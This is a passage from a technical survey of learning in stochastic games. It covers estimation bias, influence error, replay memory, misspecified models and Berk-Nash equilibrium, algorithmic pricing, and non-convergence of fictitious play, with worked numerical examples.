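or about 0.92 instead of 1. A simple game reaches it. The learner earns 1 at each stage while the opponent keeps a road open, and nothing from the moment she closes it. A learner that believes she will never close it expects 10. If she closes it with probability 0.01 at each stage, the road is worth only 9.08. The correction matters more for patient learners: at $\gamma=0.99$ and the same $e$, the simple bound is 100, which is the whole range of possible values, while the exact one is about 50. Since the exact bound is tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that improvements must come from changing what the learner optimises when it fits its model, since tighter analysis has nothing more to offer.

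The learner loses at most $2D$ by acting on the model, where $D$ bounds the error in estimated payoff. The learner chooses the strategy with the highest estimated payoff, but the model may underestimate the best strategy's payoff by up to $D$ and overestimate the chosen strategy's by up to $D$. In the numerical example, the learner could lose up to 2 out of 10 by the simple bound, or 1.83 by the exact one.

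The condition "after every history" is strict because it includes histories that would arise only if the learner behaved differently. It therefore limits influence error as well as tracking error, and the learner can't check it by watching how the opponent responds to the learner's usual play.

The bound is also of little use against many opponents who use fictitious play. Such an opponent usually chooses one action with certainty, so even a belief that matches her long-run frequencies can be far from the probabilities of her next action. In the earlier matching-pennies example, the learner put the probability of heads at 0.54 when it was 1. With $e=0.46$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the simple bound is 46, more than four times the maximum value. The bound is more useful against opponents who randomise and change gradually, but a learner that weighs all its data equally can fall well behind them too.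 If an opponent's probability of heads rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8, the average is 0.5 by the end, which is 0.3 too low. Larger errors are tolerable when the opponent's actions have little effect on the learner's payoffs and on the next state.

### Optimism in zero-sum games

The bound limits the size of the error but not its direction. In zero-sum games, we also know that the players, taken together, overestimate their future payoffs.

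Suppose that in some state the two players' estimated Q-functions sum to zero for every joint action. Each player's estimated value is what it expects from its best action against its belief about the other. This is at least as much as it would expect from playing the strategy that the other player believes it is playing. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\hat v^1(s)+\hat v^2(s)\ \ge\ \sum_{a^1,a^2}\hat\pi^1(a^1\mid s)\,\hat\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\big[\hat Q^1(s,a^1,a^2)+\hat Q^2(s,a^1,a^2)\big]=0.$$

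The sum is zero only if each believed strategy is a best reply to the other, meaning that the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium of the auxiliary game. With any other beliefs, the players expect a larger total payoff than the game can provide.

In matching pennies, the winner of each round gets $+1$ and the loser gets $-1$. Player 1 wants to match and believes that player 2 shows heads with probability 0.6, so it shows heads and expects $0.6-0.4=0.2$. Player 2 wants to mismatch and believes that player 1 shows heads with probability 0.7, so it shows tails and expects $0.7-0.3=0.4$. Together they expect 0.6 per round, but their payoffs must sum to zero. If they hold these beliefs fixed and use a discount factor of 0.9, they expect totals of 2 and 4, so their combined overestimate is 6.

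A player can still underestimate its payoff in a given round. In this round, player 2 earns 1, more than the 0.4 it expected, while player 1 loses 1 after expecting to gain 0.2. But neither player's estimate can be below the minimax value of the game, the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In matching pennies that value is 0, and both players expect more. Sayin and colleagues use the same comparison to measure how far the estimates are from the game's value.

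In a game with one state, the excess can disappear from long-run averages. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) shows that in a continuous-time version of fictitious play, where beliefs move smoothly, the gap between each player's expected and actual average payoff tends to zero, even in games that are not zero-sum. The result does not hold for every process with separate rounds. In the earlier example where two players keep choosing the same action as each other, both expect about one half per round but earn nothing, however long they play.

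### How the error passes from state to state

In a stochastic game, an error in one state's estimated value can also spread to other states, because the learner bootstraps, updating each Q-value using its own estimate of the next state's value. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that with several agents, bootstrapping also requires samples of the others' actions, and that these samples barely represent how the others behave across different states.

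We can follow the optimism in a zero-sum game by adding the two players' estimates. Write $\bar Q$ for the sum of their Q-values and $\bar v$ for the sum of their estimated state values. The stage payoffs cancel, so when the players visit state $s$ and update with step size $\beta$,

$$\bar Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,\bar Q(s,a)+\beta\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar v(s').$$

Any combined overestimate in the next state therefore enters the Q-values of the current one. In the matching-pennies example, if the Q-values start equal to the stage payoffs and $\beta=1$, the players' estimated values sum to 0.6. After one update, their Q-values sum to 0.54 for every joint action, so the auxiliary game is no longer zero-sum, although the real game still is. The sum of the estimated values is then 1.14, rises to about 1.63 after another update, and approaches 6 as updates continue.

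Now suppose that there are two states and the game alternates between them whatever the players do. They play matching pennies in both. In state A their beliefs are 0.6 and 0.7 as before, while in state B both believe that the other shows heads with probability one half, as in equilibrium. The combined estimates satisfy

$$\bar v(A)=0.6+0.9\,\bar v(B),\qquad \bar v(B)=0.9\,\bar v(A).$$

They are about 3.16 in A and 2.84 in B. The players have equilibrium beliefs in B, but they overestimate its value almost as much as A's because they expect to return to A, so more data about B would not help. Sayin and colleagues prove that the overestimation disappears if both players update their Q-values slowly enough compared with their beliefs about strategies.

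Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) found this kind of optimism in practice in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two independent deep Q-learners, which use neural networks to estimate action values, to play the video game Pong against each other. A player received 1 for scoring a point and −1 for conceding one, so two equally good players should expect about 0. In most situations, both learners predicted about 0.5. Their predictions still responded sensibly to play, falling for the player the ball was approaching and rising for the other.

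This bias has been measured, but the stationarity assumption may not be its cause. Q-learning takes the maximum of noisy estimates, so it tends to select actions whose values it has overestimated. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) gives the standard single-agent result: with $m$ actions and independent errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the average overestimate in an update can reach $\gamma\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$. For the four actions in Pong, that is $0.6\gamma\epsilon$, and bootstrapping carries it into other estimates. The matching-pennies calculation has no such noise, and its excess comes entirely from the beliefs. Tampuu and colleagues attribute their result to the maximisation bias and suggest double Q-learning, a variant designed to reduce it. Any overestimate that remained with double Q-learning would be better evidence that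 the changing opponent has an effect.

### Ignoring the opponent's reaction

Influence error can be large even when the learner has an accurate record of the opponent's play. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat: she cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous action. Both players have cooperated so far, so the learner has only seen her cooperate and is sure she will continue.

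With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner expects $5/(1-0.9)=50$ from always defecting and 30 from always cooperating, so it defects. It earns 5 in the first round, but then the opponent defects too, and it earns 1 in every later round. Its discounted total is $5+0.9\times 10=14$. The learner has overestimated the value of defecting by 36 and given up a strategy worth 30.

All of this is influence error. The opponent's current strategy is to cooperate, and the learner would earn 50 if she kept to it. But the learner doesn't account for how its own defection will change what she does next. Ozdaglar and colleagues call players myopic if they disregard this effect, even if they plan far ahead in other respects.

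Adding the learner's last action to the state removes the error. Tit-for-tat is then a stationary strategy, and ordinary dynamic programming gives the right values:

| Learner's last action | Value of cooperating now | Value of defecting now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperate | 30 | 29.3 |
| Defect | 27 | 25.3 |

These values assume that the learner plays optimally afterwards, which means cooperating in both cases. Defecting once and then cooperating again therefore lowers the payoff by only 0.7, compared with 16 for defecting forever. This remedy works because a single action captures everything the opponent remembers, whereas a fictitious player's counts keep growing.

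Learning about reactions by trial and error also requires that the learner can recover from a mistake. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* gives an extreme "heaven-hell" example, in which the learner must choose between praying and cursing, and no algorithm can be sure to succeed without knowing beforehand which is right. Stochastic games can have the same problem, since an action may lead to a state that the players can never leave.

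External regret, a common measure of learning performance, hides influence error. It is how much more the best fixed action would have earned than the learner did, against the same sequence of opponent actions. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that always cooperates has a regret of 2 per round, because defecting against the same cooperative actions would have earned 5 instead of 3. A learner that always defects has no regret, because cooperating would have earned less in every round. By this measure, the learner that earns 1 per round does better than the one that earns 3. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) makes the same point with different payoffs and explains that external regret treats the opponent as if she did not adapt.

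Policy regret compares the learner's payoff with what the best fixed policy would have earned, given the responses that policy would have caused. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of about 2 per round, and always cooperating has none. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to stochastic games. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies opponents who respond to the learner's last $m$ policies, where each policy lasts for a whole episode. If the learner keeps one policy for $m$ episodes, such an opponent settles on a fixed response, which is the response used in the comparison.

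*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) constructs an opponent with a short memory against whom no learner can have both low external regret and low policy regret. But it also shows that if both players use suitably stable algorithms with low external regret, neither has policy regret in expectation. So for some pairs of learners, ignoring influence on the opponent does less harm than the tit-for-tat example suggests.

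A learner can gain by accounting for its influence on the opponent. In *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?*, de Farias and Megiddo (2003) gave an early example, an algorithm that chooses among given strategies by considering their long-term effect on the opponent. It can bring about cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where previous algorithms of this type ended in mutual defection.

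### Old experience in a learner's memory

Independent learners form no belief about the opponent, but the data they keep can lead them to make the same errors. A deep Q-learner usually stores past transitions in a replay memory, or replay buffer. Each transition consists of a state, the learner's own action, the payoff and the next state. The learner trains on random samples from this memory, which makes learning more stable and lets it use each observation many times. The opponent's strategy at the time affects the stored payoff and next state, but the learner has no record of that strategy.

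In the two-state game, suppose the opponent used to cooperate with probability 0.75 in the rich state and now does so with probability 0.55. If half of the stored transitions for each of the learner's actions come from each period, the learner will estimate values as if she cooperated with probability 0.65. It will value the rich state at 2.75, although its best reply to her present strategy is worth only 2.45. A fictitious player would make the same tracking error by counting her actions over both periods. The stored transitions can also introduce influence error. Against tit-for-tat, many of them may be defections that earned 5 because the learner had cooperated in the round before.

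Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two remedies. One, importance sampling, weights each stored transition by the current probability of the other agents' actions divided by their probability when it was stored. In the two-state example, a stored cooperation from the earlier period would get a weight of $0.55/0.75$, or about 0.73, and a stored defection $0.45/0.25=1.8$. This corrects the average, but the weights can vary so much that a few transitions dominate it. The method also requires knowing the other agents' strategies, which is reasonable when one designer trains all of them but not when the opponent is independent.

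The other remedy attaches a "fingerprint" to each transition to show roughly when it was collected. Foerster and colleagues used the number of training rounds completed and the current rate of random exploration. The learner can then estimate different values for different stages of the others' learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests recording the version of the policy. The learner can use a fingerprint to tell which data are old, but not to predict how its own actions will change the others.

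In the experiments, teams of three or five independently learning soldiers fought equally large teams in the computer game StarCraft. The enemy followed a fixed program, so the only agents whose behavior changed were the learner's own teammates. Fingerprints greatly improved the results for networks without memory, and importance sampling improved them slightly. Both helped less in networks with memory, and neither helped those networks in the three-soldier game. A network with memory could often infer the stage of training from its observations, for example from teammates moving at random. Replaying old data without either correction still did better than no replay in every case.

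The evidence on how much data to keep is mixed. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that QMIX, a method for training cooperative teams, learned more stably with a memory of 5,000 episodes than with 20,000. *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (Graf, Zobernig and colleagues, 2021) simulated two learning firms competing on price and found that when neither had a capacity limit, convergence to equilibrium depended critically on memory size. By contrast with the QMIX result, *FM3Q* (2024) found that larger memories improved training in zero-sum games between two teams and that small ones caused instability, possibly because old data keep a learner from reacting too strongly to the opponent's latest strategy, much as averaging does in fictitious play.

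These experiments measured performance, stability or convergence, not how far old data shifted the estimated values, so they give no estimate of the bias to compare with the 0.5 in Pong. A longer memory reduces noise and makes the data more varied, but also makes the average transition older, so the best length depends on how quickly the other agents change.

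## Wrong beliefs that the evidence keeps confirming

A learner with a misspecified model ends up with the best of its wrong hypotheses, and its own behaviour may keep producing data that seem to fit that hypothesis.

### Where beliefs settle

In 1966 Berk worked out what happens to a Bayesian's beliefs when every hypothesis is false. His result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a hypothesis $Q_\theta$ is from the true distribution $Q$:

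$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}.$$

The divergence of a hypothesis is the average difference between the logarithm of an observation's true probability and the logarithm of its probability under the hypothesis. It is zero only if the hypothesis matches the true distribution. Berk proved that when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

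The proof that Esponda and Pouzo sketch depends on how evidence accumulates. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each observation. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a sum with one term per observation, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences. In the earlier example of a fair coin, the best hypothesis is a 0.6 probability of heads, with a divergence of about 0.020, and the next best is 0.3, with a divergence of about 0.087. If the learner starts with equal odds and half the tosses come up heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 over 0.3 are about 800 to 1 after 100 tosses and 630,000 to 1 after 200.

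A fictitious player has far more hypotheses, because it considers every stationary strategy. Suppose that in the long run the game spends a share $m(s)$ of its stages in state $s$, and that the opponent plays action $a^2$ in a fraction $f(a^2\mid s)$ of them. The closest stationary strategy is the one that minimises

$$\sum_s m(s)\sum_{a^2} f(a^2\mid s)\ln\frac{f(a^2\mid s)}{\pi^2(a^2\mid s)}.$$

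The inner sum is the divergence between the observed frequencies in state $s$ and the hypothesis. It is never negative and is zero only if the two match. The best fit therefore reproduces the opponent's long-run frequencies in every state that the game keeps visiting, and a player who counts actions state by state will find it. Berk's theorem requires independent draws, which the opponent's actions may not be, but Esponda and Pouzo note that Shalizi extended the result to dependent data in 2009.

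The formula omits any link between what the opponent does in one state and what she does in the next. It also does not restrict beliefs about states the game never visits.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

In Berk's theorem the data arrive whatever the learner does. In a game the learner's actions affect what it sees, so its behaviour and its beliefs have to fit each other. Esponda and Pouzo called such a fit a Berk-Nash equilibrium in the paper of that name, published in 2016. It has two conditions:

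- Each player's strategy is optimal given that player's belief.
- Each belief puts all its probability on the hypotheses closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the process that the players' strategies actually generate.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, although it may never converge. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the players' models include the truth and the data are rich enough to identify it.

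Their example of an overconfident worker shows how well a wrong model can fit. The numbers here are chosen for simplicity. The worker's average output is the sum of ability and effort, multiplied by a return the worker has to learn. Ability and the return are both 1, but the worker is certain that ability is 2. An effort of $a$ reduces the worker's payoff by $a^2/2$, so the best effort equals the return, which is 1.

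At effort $a$ the average output is $1+a$, and the worker infers a return of $(1+a)/(2+a)$. The worker then chooses an effort equal to this inferred return. Effort and inferred return are equal at about 0.618. There the worker expects an output of $2.618\times 0.618$, or 1.618, which matches the average output. If the worker raised effort to 1 for a while, output would rise to 2 but the inferred return only to 2/3, so the worker would go back to working too little.

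A stochastic game also has a state that changes with the learner's actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extended the idea to a single agent in such an environment. An equilibrium is now a long-run distribution $m(s,a)$ over states and actions. The agent's actions must be optimal given its belief about the transition probabilities, and the belief must minimise

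$$\sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

The distribution must also stay the same from one stage to the next under the true transition probabilities. Because $m$ weights the errors, a hypothesis can be the best fit even if it is badly wrong about a state the agent rarely visits.

Esponda and Pouzo show that steady states of Bayesian learning have this form under any one of three conditions: the agent believes that the current state does not affect the next one, the data single out one best-fitting hypothesis whatever the agent does, or the agent keeps visiting every state. Otherwise, a steady state may depend on the agent's expectation of learning more. In a static problem, an agent never expects to lose by learning something, but here an action changes the state as well as the agent's belief, so the agent may avoid an action for fear of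 what it would learn in a worse state.

### An example with correct frequencies and the wrong plan

A learner makes repeated trips of two stages each. Every trip starts in state 1, where the learner can walk or go. Walking subtracts 0.1 from the learner's payoff and always leads to state 2. Going subtracts nothing, but it leads to state 2 only if the opponent plays L in state 1, and otherwise the trip earns nothing. In state 2 the learner earns 1 if the opponent plays L and 0 if she plays R. There is no discounting within a trip. The opponent plays L for a thousand trips, then R for a thousand, and keeps alternating whatever the learner does.

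After many of these phases, a learner who always walks has seen L half the time in each state. It therefore values state 2 at 0.5, walking at $0.5-0.1=0.4$, and going at $0.5\times 0.5=0.25$, so it keeps walking.

| Action | Learner's estimate | True value when she plays L | True value when she plays R | True average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walk | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Go | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

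Going is better by 0.1 on every trip, in both kinds of phase. The learner's frequencies are exactly right, and so is its estimate for the action it takes. Its mistake is to multiply the two frequencies of one half, which would be correct if the opponent's actions in the two states were independent. But when she plays L in state 1 she also plays L in state 2, so going succeeds half the time instead of a quarter.

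Experimenting does not correct this. Suppose the learner goes on a random tenth of its trips. Those trips never reach state 2 when the opponent is playing R, so L now makes up $1/1.9$, or about 53%, of what the learner sees there. It values walking at about 0.43 and going at 0.26. A learner that always went would see only L in state 2, so it would value walking at 0.9 and going at 0.5, and would start to walk. However often the learner goes, walking has the higher value under its best-fitting stationary model.

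An independent Q-learner whose steps are small enough to average over many phases makes the same mistake, because it uses its estimate for state 2 to calculate the value of going. A simpler learner that averaged the total payoff of whole trips, separately for each first action, would do better here. With a few experiments in each phase, it would find that going earns more.

To fit the example to the 2021 definition, we can include the opponent's last action in the state and let each phase end at random with a small fixed probability. The learner's model is then misspecified because, under all its hypotheses, the opponent's last action does not help predict her next one. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, describes a job seeker with a similar problem. Most of the worker's searches happen in bad times because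 firms lay people off more often when new jobs are harder to find. Not realising this, the worker becomes too pessimistic and accepts wages that are too low.

### Self-confirming and subjective equilibria

In a self-confirming equilibrium, an earlier concept from economics, each player's strategy is optimal given beliefs that agree with everything the player observes, but those beliefs can be wrong about situations that never arise. The wrong beliefs can last even when the truth is among the player's hypotheses, because the player lacks the observations that would reveal it. Battigalli (1987) and Fudenberg and Levine (1993) introduced the concept independently, according to Formenti's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026).

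The earlier two-by-two game shows the difference. The learner earns 2 per round from row 2, but would earn 3 from row 1 once the opponent responded by moving to column 2. A learner that considers this response possible but unlikely may keep playing row 2, and nothing it sees will contradict its belief. If it played row 1 for long enough, it would discover the response. A learner that considers only stationary strategies would see the same move to column 2, but would conclude that the opponent plays column 2 more often than it had thought. Row 2 would still look better, so the learner would go back to it.

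By contrast, the learner that always walks already has observations that contradict its model. In the model, the opponent's two actions on a trip match only half the time, so ten matching trips in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, yet the learner sees a match on every trip. If beliefs had to agree with the full record, always walking would not be part of a self-confirming equilibrium. The record supports the learner's belief only because the learner reduces the record to one frequency per state.

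*Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty for Dynamic Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2020) studies a third kind of wrong belief. The players' decisions jointly determine variables such as a market price, but each player believes these variables are exogenous, meaning that nothing the players do affects them. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given this belief, and each player has the correct distribution for the whole sequence of variables. Such a player would know about the long phases of L and R and would therefore go. These players make no tracking error, but they can make an influence error.

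In Arslan and Yüksel's example, each energy consumer uses 0, 1 or 2 units. The price per unit equals average consumption, and each unit is worth 1 to the consumer. If average consumption is 1, the price is 1, so consumers who take the price as given are indifferent between all three amounts. With two consumers, one can therefore use 2 units and the other none. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the first consumer could cut back to 1 unit, lower the price to 0.5 and gain 0.5. With a hundred consumers, someone using 2 units would gain only 0.01 by cutting back to 1. Arslan and Yüksel prove more generally that their equilibria are approximately Nash when there are many small players.

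| Type of equilibrium | What beliefs must get right | What can stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Everything the player observes | What would happen after actions nobody takes |
| Berk-Nash | As much as the player's hypotheses allow | Even patterns the player sees all the time |
| Subjective, with exogenous variables | The distribution of the variables that others help determine | How the player's own actions change those variables |

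Other versions fall between these. Empirical evidence equilibria, for example, require beliefs to match the data given a chosen summary of the past. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) defines a subjective equilibrium for independent learners that each model their surroundings as an MDP. These subjective equilibria are stable points of independent learning, and a learner can check from its own local information whether it is in one.

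### Firms that leave out a rival's price

Pricing is the main economic application of these ideas. In 1975 Kirman modelled firms that wrongly believe demand depends on their own price but not on a rival's. Much like an independent learner, such a firm treats its rival as part of the environment and mistakes the rival's effect on its sales for noise.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study a common pricing method of this kind. Each firm fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, sets the price that would maximise profit if the line were correct, adds the result to its data and repeats. In one of their examples, two firms have no costs and the average demand for firm 1 is

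$$q_1=1-p_1+\tfrac12 p_2,$$

with the same formula reversed for firm 2. The Nash price is 2/3 and earns each firm 4/9 per period. The price that maximises their joint profit, which Baek and colleagues call the monopoly price, is 1 and earns each firm 1/2.

If the firms' past prices varied independently around 2/3, each firm would estimate the true slope of −1 and keep charging 2/3. Suppose instead their prices have always moved together. Whenever firm 1 raised its price by 1, it lost one unit of sales from its own increase but gained half a unit from its rival's. Its fitted line is $q_1=1-\frac12 p_1$, and the best price on that line is 1. Firm 2 reaches the same conclusion. Both then charge the monopoly price and sell exactly what they expected. With the rival at 1, either firm could raise its profit from 0.5 to about 0.56 by charging 0.75, but its fitted line predicts a lower profit at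 that price. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

The prices need not move together at the start. Baek and colleagues have each firm start by setting random prices independently. If both firms start with low prices, they learn that they should charge more. Their prices rise together, which makes demand look less sensitive to price, so they raise them further. When the firms' starting prices have the same average and very little random variation, prices approach 1 in the long run if that average is below 2/3 and stay where they started if it is between 2/3 and 1. In simulations that started around 0.66, just below the Nash price, about a quarter of runs stayed near that price and the rest moved close to 1. High prices also appeared in simulations fitted to the Greater Boston rental market, with varied products and a more realistic form of demand.

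Other work shows that this depends heavily on how firms experiment. According to Baek and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues showed in 2015 that prices below, at or above the Nash level can all persist, depending on the early history. Baek and colleagues also describe two papers from 2026, one by Light and Wang and one by Yang and colleagues, in which firms keep making small independent changes to their prices. Prices then converge to the Nash level unless something links the firms, such as correlated experiments or imitation. This fits the explanation, since independent variation lets a firm separate the effect of its own price from the effect of its rival's. Baek and colleagues likewise find that more random variation at the start brings prices closer to the Nash level.

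In 2020, Calvano and colleagues offered a different explanation for high algorithmic prices. In their simulations, Q-learning programs learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts, so a firm that undercut its rival lost more later than it gained immediately. This requires programs to react to their rivals' past prices. Baek and colleagues object that the result is sensitive to the definition of the state, the discount factor and the rate of experimentation, and that firms usually rely on simpler methods. The firms in their own model never see a rival's price and have no strategy for punishing a rival.

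Both mechanisms produce high prices in their own models, so we can't infer from the simulations why prices are high in a particular market. Forcing one firm to cut its price briefly would help distinguish them. A rival that had learned to punish would respond with a sharp, temporary cut of its own, while a rival fitting a line to a long history would hardly change its price, because it would have only a few new observations. The right remedy may also depend on the mechanism. Giving firms data on their rivals' prices could correct the omitted-variable bias, but it would also give an algorithm the information it needs to punish.

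### Which wrong models last

The pricing firms keep their model whatever happens. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two competing firms instead choose their models as part of the game. Each firm can treat its rival's price as fixed or assume that it reacts to the firm's own price. In equilibrium, the firms may still be wrong about how the rival would respond to prices they do not charge.

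*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) studies which models would spread if players with higher actual payoffs became more common. Players meet in pairs, can tell which model the other uses, and fit their own model to their data. A wrong model can invade a population of players whose model is correct. In one construction, the most successful invading model resembles an illusion of control, in that the player believes the outcome depends only on its own strategy. Against an opponent with a correct model, this player ends up choosing the strategy that would be best if it could commit in advance and let the opponent respond.

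The game with two rows and two columns shows why this can work. Suppose a learner has played each row long enough for the opponent to adjust to it, and has earned about 3 per round from row 1 and 2 from row 2. If it thinks that only its own row matters, it will choose row 1 and earn 3. A learner that counts how often the opponent plays each column, and treats those frequencies as a stationary strategy, will choose row 2 and earn 2. Ignoring the opponent is the cruder mistake, but it earns more here because the learner's past payoffs already reflect her response.

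A wrong model's success can also depend on how common it is. He and Libgober describe cases in which players with a wrong model do worse than other players while they are rare, whichever kind of opponent they face, but do better once they are common, because they then mostly meet each other, see different data and form more profitable beliefs. In another application, players group several decision points together and assume that an opponent acts with the same probabilities at all of them. This is close to the stationarity assumption, which pools every visit to a state. He and Libgober find that such players can invade a population of players with correct models and then coexist with them.

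Some wrong models still lead to the best action. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies agents whose costs depend on a weighted sum of their neighbours' actions. An agent that treats this sum as a constant plus noise learns its correct average, which is all it needs to choose the best action, so the agents end up at the Nash equilibrium. In the trips between two states, by contrast, the learner needed to know how often L occurred twice in a row, which it could not work out from the two averages. Agents in the network games that pay attention to only some of their neighbours generally do not reach the Nash equilibrium, and their total cost may be higher or lower than at the equilibrium.

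Engineers may also choose a simplified model on purpose and let the program adjust it. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) do this for a defender protecting a computer network from an attacker. In conjectural online learning, their method, each player keeps probabilities over a set of possible models, updates them by Bayes' rule, and improves its strategy by looking a few steps ahead in a model drawn from them. For example, the defender has to guess how far ahead the attacker plans. Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures converge to the best fits available and describe the steady state as a variant of Berk-Nash equilibrium. In simulations based on a test network of 64 servers, the method converged faster than existing reinforcement learning techniques.

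*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) gives a way to compute such steady states for a single agent. An equilibrium is hard to find because a small change in belief can make the agent switch abruptly from one action to another. Zhu and Han smooth these jumps by rewarding the agent for some randomness in its choices. Their learning algorithm tries out candidate models, discards the implausible ones and searches more finely among the rest. It searches only within the family of models it starts with, so it can't find the opponent's reactions if that family leaves them out.

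## When two such learners fail to settle

The learners in the previous section settled, even if their beliefs were wrong. Two learners using fictitious play can also keep changing forever, and this can happen in a game with only one state.

### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Shapley published a game in which fictitious play never settles. In a simple version, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 if both choose the same number. Player 2 earns 1 if its number is one below player 1's, with 3 counting as one below 1. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses every number with probability 1/3 and earns 1/3 per round on average.

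Suppose both open with 1, and an indifferent player repeats its last action. Play then passes through the same six pairs of actions again and again, in longer and longer runs:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who earns 1 | Rounds, first time | Rounds, second time |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | Player 1 | 1 | 29 |
| 1 | 3 | Player 2 | 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 3 | Player 1 | 4 | 66 |
| 3 | 2 | Player 2 | 7 | 98 |
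| 2 | 2 | Player 1 | 12 | 145 |
| 2 | 1 | Player 2 | 19 | 214 |

In every run, one player is replying to an action the other has stopped playing, and eventually each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Take a late run in which player 1 plays 1 and player 2 plays 3. At the start, player 1 believes that player 2 will play 1 with probability 0.59 and 3 with probability 0.13, so it plays 1 and expects 0.59 per round, but it earns nothing. As player 2 keeps playing 3, the two probabilities converge, and when both reach 0.41 player 1 changes to 3. Meanwhile, player 2 has earned 1 in every round, and its estimate that player 1 will play 1 has risen from 0.41 to 0.59. It therefore keeps playing 3 long after player 1 has changed, and earns nothing during that time.

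Beliefs can converge even when the runs keep growing. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on in rock-paper-scissors, a zero-sum game. The run after the first 900 rounds lasts 61 rounds, about 6% of the record by its end. The run after the first 90,000 lasts 601, less than 1%. Each run therefore moves the beliefs less than the one before. In Shapley's game, the latest run always makes up about a third of the record, so the beliefs keep going round the same loop.

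Monderer and Sela (1997), in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions*, give a short proof for a closely related game. The six pairs on the cycle pay one player 3 and the other 2 (many other values would work), and the remaining three pairs pay nothing. A fictitious player switches only to an action that would have paid more against the opponent's latest action, because that action is the only new evidence. Suppose player 1 also has a fourth action that always pays 1.8. Player 1 always earns at least 2 on the cycle, so it never switches to this safe action. But if its beliefs converged to one third for each of player 2's three actions, its other actions would be worth only 5/3, and it would have to switch. The beliefs therefore cannot converge.

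The cycle also arises without counting. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary theory in which successful actions become more common, approaches the same six-step cycle. Players can also do better by cycling than in equilibrium. In the simple version of Shapley's game, their payoffs on the cycle total 1 in every round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium.

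### Beliefs that converge while the players miscoordinate

In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Kreps, two players who need to choose different actions always choose the same one. Unlike in Shapley's game, their beliefs converge to the mixed equilibrium. Each player chooses each action as often as someone tossing a fair coin would. Two people tossing separate coins would choose differently half the time, but these players never do, because their separate records leave out which actions occurred together. Fudenberg and Levine take this to show "the drawbacks of identifying a cycle with its average".

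Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove that in almost every coordination game with two actions each, two fictitious players who pick at random when indifferent eventually coordinate and then do so forever. Suppose the players have to match but always miss, so that every round is either A against B or B against A. Then player 2 has played B exactly as often as player 1 has played A. Both frequencies would have to converge to the mixed equilibrium, but that equilibrium usually gives player 1's A and player 2's B different probabilities. The Fudenberg–Kreps game is one of the exceptions, and even there permanent failure requires irrational numbers in the payoffs or initial weights, such as the $\sqrt2$ in the example.

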